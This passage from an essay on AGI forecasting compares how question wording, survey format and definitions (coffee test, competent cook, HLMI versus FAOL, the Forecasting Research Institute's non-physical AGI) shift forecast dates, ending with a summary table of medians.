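One person could therefore have caused the whole rise from 56% to 73% with about Ṁ516, though Manifold's own formula may differ in detail. Nothing suggests that one person did this, but it can't be ruled out from the price alone. One commenter noticed a large jump between the markets for 2029 and 2030 and asked why. Nobody had offered a reason to expect so much progress in that one year.

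Gary Marcus's competent cook is a harder kitchen test, which he described as an extension of Wozniak's cup of coffee. It was one of five tasks he proposed in 2022, after Elon Musk said he would be surprised if AGI hadn't arrived by 2029. Marcus offered to bet Musk $100,000 that it wouldn't arrive by then. To win, Musk would have needed an AI that could do at least three of the five tasks.

In September 2025, the 302 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook* put the chance of this happening before 2030 at 26%. That is less than half of the coffee market's 56% two months later, even though the cook question's deadline is a year later. We should expect the cook's chance to be lower, since almost any robot that can cook dinner in any kitchen can also make coffee, but not the other way round. The two forecasts come from different people on different sites, so we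 can't tell how much of the difference is due to the task.

In mid-2026, the traders thought a robot would probably make the coffee before 2029, while the median Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system was 2033. If both groups held roughly the same views about robots, they weren't treating the ability to make coffee as proof of AGI.

### Every task or every occupation

The largest effect of wording appears in surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues. Some respondents estimated the date of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every *task*, and others estimated the date of full automation of labour (FAOL), which covers every *occupation*.

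Both questions require unaided machines to do the work "better and more cheaply than human workers", and both include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." So if respondents read the questions as written, neither the cost requirement nor the need for a body can explain a difference between the answers.

The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047 and of full automation of labor (FAOL) by 2116, a difference of 69 years. A later survey, with answers from December 2024, came out only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, that survey's dates were 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for FAOL.

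| Answers collected | HLMI | FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Both the order of the dates and the gap between them are puzzling. If machines can do every task in a surgeon's job, it is hard to see what part of the job they can't do. The earlier arithmetic showed that missing just 5% of tasks could keep a machine out of most occupations, but that doesn't explain the order, because HLMI includes every task.

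Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. They offer several possibilities:

- **Disruption.** Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. People who expected a war or a ban on AI research might have given later dates for FAOL.
- **Concrete examples.** Before the FAOL question, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also named an occupation likely to be among the last to go. Thinking about particular jobs may have made the whole project seem harder.
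- **Physical work.** Respondents may have pictured an occupation as including work with the hands, but a task as something done on a computer.
- **Adoption.** Respondents may have ignored the instruction and estimated when machines would actually replace everyone.

The survey's own results count somewhat against the explanation from physical work. Respondents most often named computer and mathematical jobs as the last to be automated, followed by scientific jobs. If they had thought physical work was the main obstacle, they should have named plumbers and roofers. Healthcare came third, however, and it includes the physical work of surgeons and nurses.

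Concrete examples seem more likely than disruption to explain part of the difference. A researcher could test their effect by asking one group the FAOL question with the list of jobs and another group the same question without it.

The method of calculation may also widen the gap. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities, and the researchers fitted a curve to them and averaged the curves. Both steps involve judgement, as Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* Half of the respondents gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, so a median 93 years away can lie far beyond any date they considered. Suppose somebody gives FAOL a 30% chance within 50 years. If the chance of it arriving in a given year, assuming it hasn't already, stays constant, the 50% date is 97 years away, but if the total probability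 rises in a straight line, it is 83 years away.

The forecast dates for a 10% chance are much closer together. In the 2023 survey, they were 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL.

The format of a question can change the forecast date even when the definition stays the same. Respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years put HLMI 34 years away on average, while those who gave years for fixed probabilities put it 17 years away. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight. The 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year shift in the HLMI date between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out.

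Readers can also confuse the definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites the 69-year gap as an example of framing effects, but describes HLMI as the ability to carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That definition comes from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, who used the same name for a much easier milestone. Under their definition, a machine has to carry out most professions instead of every task, and it only has to match a typical human instead of outperforming people. Their definition also doesn't mention cost.

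Forecast dates also depend on who answers the survey. Portfolio reports that the newest survey had a response rate of 10%, that the final analysis included 1,580 people, and that researchers at leading AI companies were probably underrepresented. A low response rate doesn't necessarily bias the result. In the peer-reviewed version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found that most groups of researchers had responded to the 2023 survey at similar rates.

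### A definition without physical work

The Forecasting Research Institute limits its definition of AGI to mainly non-physical occupations. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, summarises the definition as AI that outperforms the top 10% of professionals on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. The cost limit is generous, but the standard of skill is high enough that an AI accountant as good as the average accountant would fail.

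The institute's expert panel gave a median date of 2050 in a survey from April and May 2026. The institute's superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave a median of 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert put the chance of that at 80%. This implies a roughly 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), so the experts' median would be later than 2050 without that assumption.

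This is hard to reconcile with the researchers' date of 2042 for HLMI. A machine that did every task better and more cheaply than human workers would satisfy most of the institute's definition, and it could also do physical work such as laying bricks. HLMI should therefore arrive at about the same time or later, but its median date is eight years earlier. Differences in the people surveyed and the format of the questions evidently had more effect on the dates than leaving out physical work.

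Comparing two answers from the same panel avoids part of this problem. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected AI to succeed on 80% of eight-hour software tasks by 2030, 20 years before the panel's date for AGI. Breadth probably accounts for much of the difference, since the definition of AGI covers many kinds of work besides software.

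A precise question doesn't make people agree, however. For the same software milestone, the superforecasters' median was 2028 and the public's was 2037.

All these dates may be too late. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. But 18 months of progress on measurable AI capabilities is limited evidence about a date decades away, particularly for robots.

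Lee also describes the *State of AI Report 2026*, in which the investor Nathan Benaich ended a list of nine predictions with "AGI 2027". Unlike these forecasters, he did not define what he was predicting. Benaich marks his predictions every year, and if one has several conditions, he requires all of them to be met. This one has no conditions to check, so in a year's time he could mark it right or wrong by choosing a suitable test.

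### Able to do the job, or doing it

In *My AI Opinions*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives separate forecasts for capability and adoption. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 50% chance of arriving by 2034. He gives a 25% chance that AI will actually be doing half of those jobs within three years of that point, and a 50% chance that it will within ten.

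Adding the two medians gives an adoption date of about 2044, though medians don't add exactly. If the researchers in the surveys expected a similar delay, confusing adoption with feasibility would explain about ten of the 56 years between HLMI and FAOL. It would explain the rest only if they expected the economy to change much more slowly.

The table lists the forecasts from the earliest median to the latest, followed by the two kitchen tests, for which forecasters gave a probability instead of a date. If the order depended on whether a definition requires a body or a low price, the definitions that require neither would all come first.

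| Definition | Body required? | Cost clause? | Adoption required? | Median date (when forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | No | No | No | September 2027 (October 2026) |
| First general AI system (Metaculus) | Yes, to build a model car | No | No | November 2030 (October 2026) |
| AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs (Alexander) | No | No | No | 2034 |
| HLMI | Yes | Cheaper than people | No | 2042 (December 2024) |
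| AI doing half of knowledge-work jobs (Alexander) | No | No | Yes | About 2044 |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | No | At most five times the human cost | No | 2050, if before 2100 (April–May 2026) |
| FAOL | Yes | Cheaper than people | No | 2098 (December 2024) |
| Coffee test (Manifold) | Yes | No | No | 73% chance before 2029 (May 2026) |
| Competent cook (Metaculus) | Yes | No | No | 26% chance before 2030 (September 2025) |
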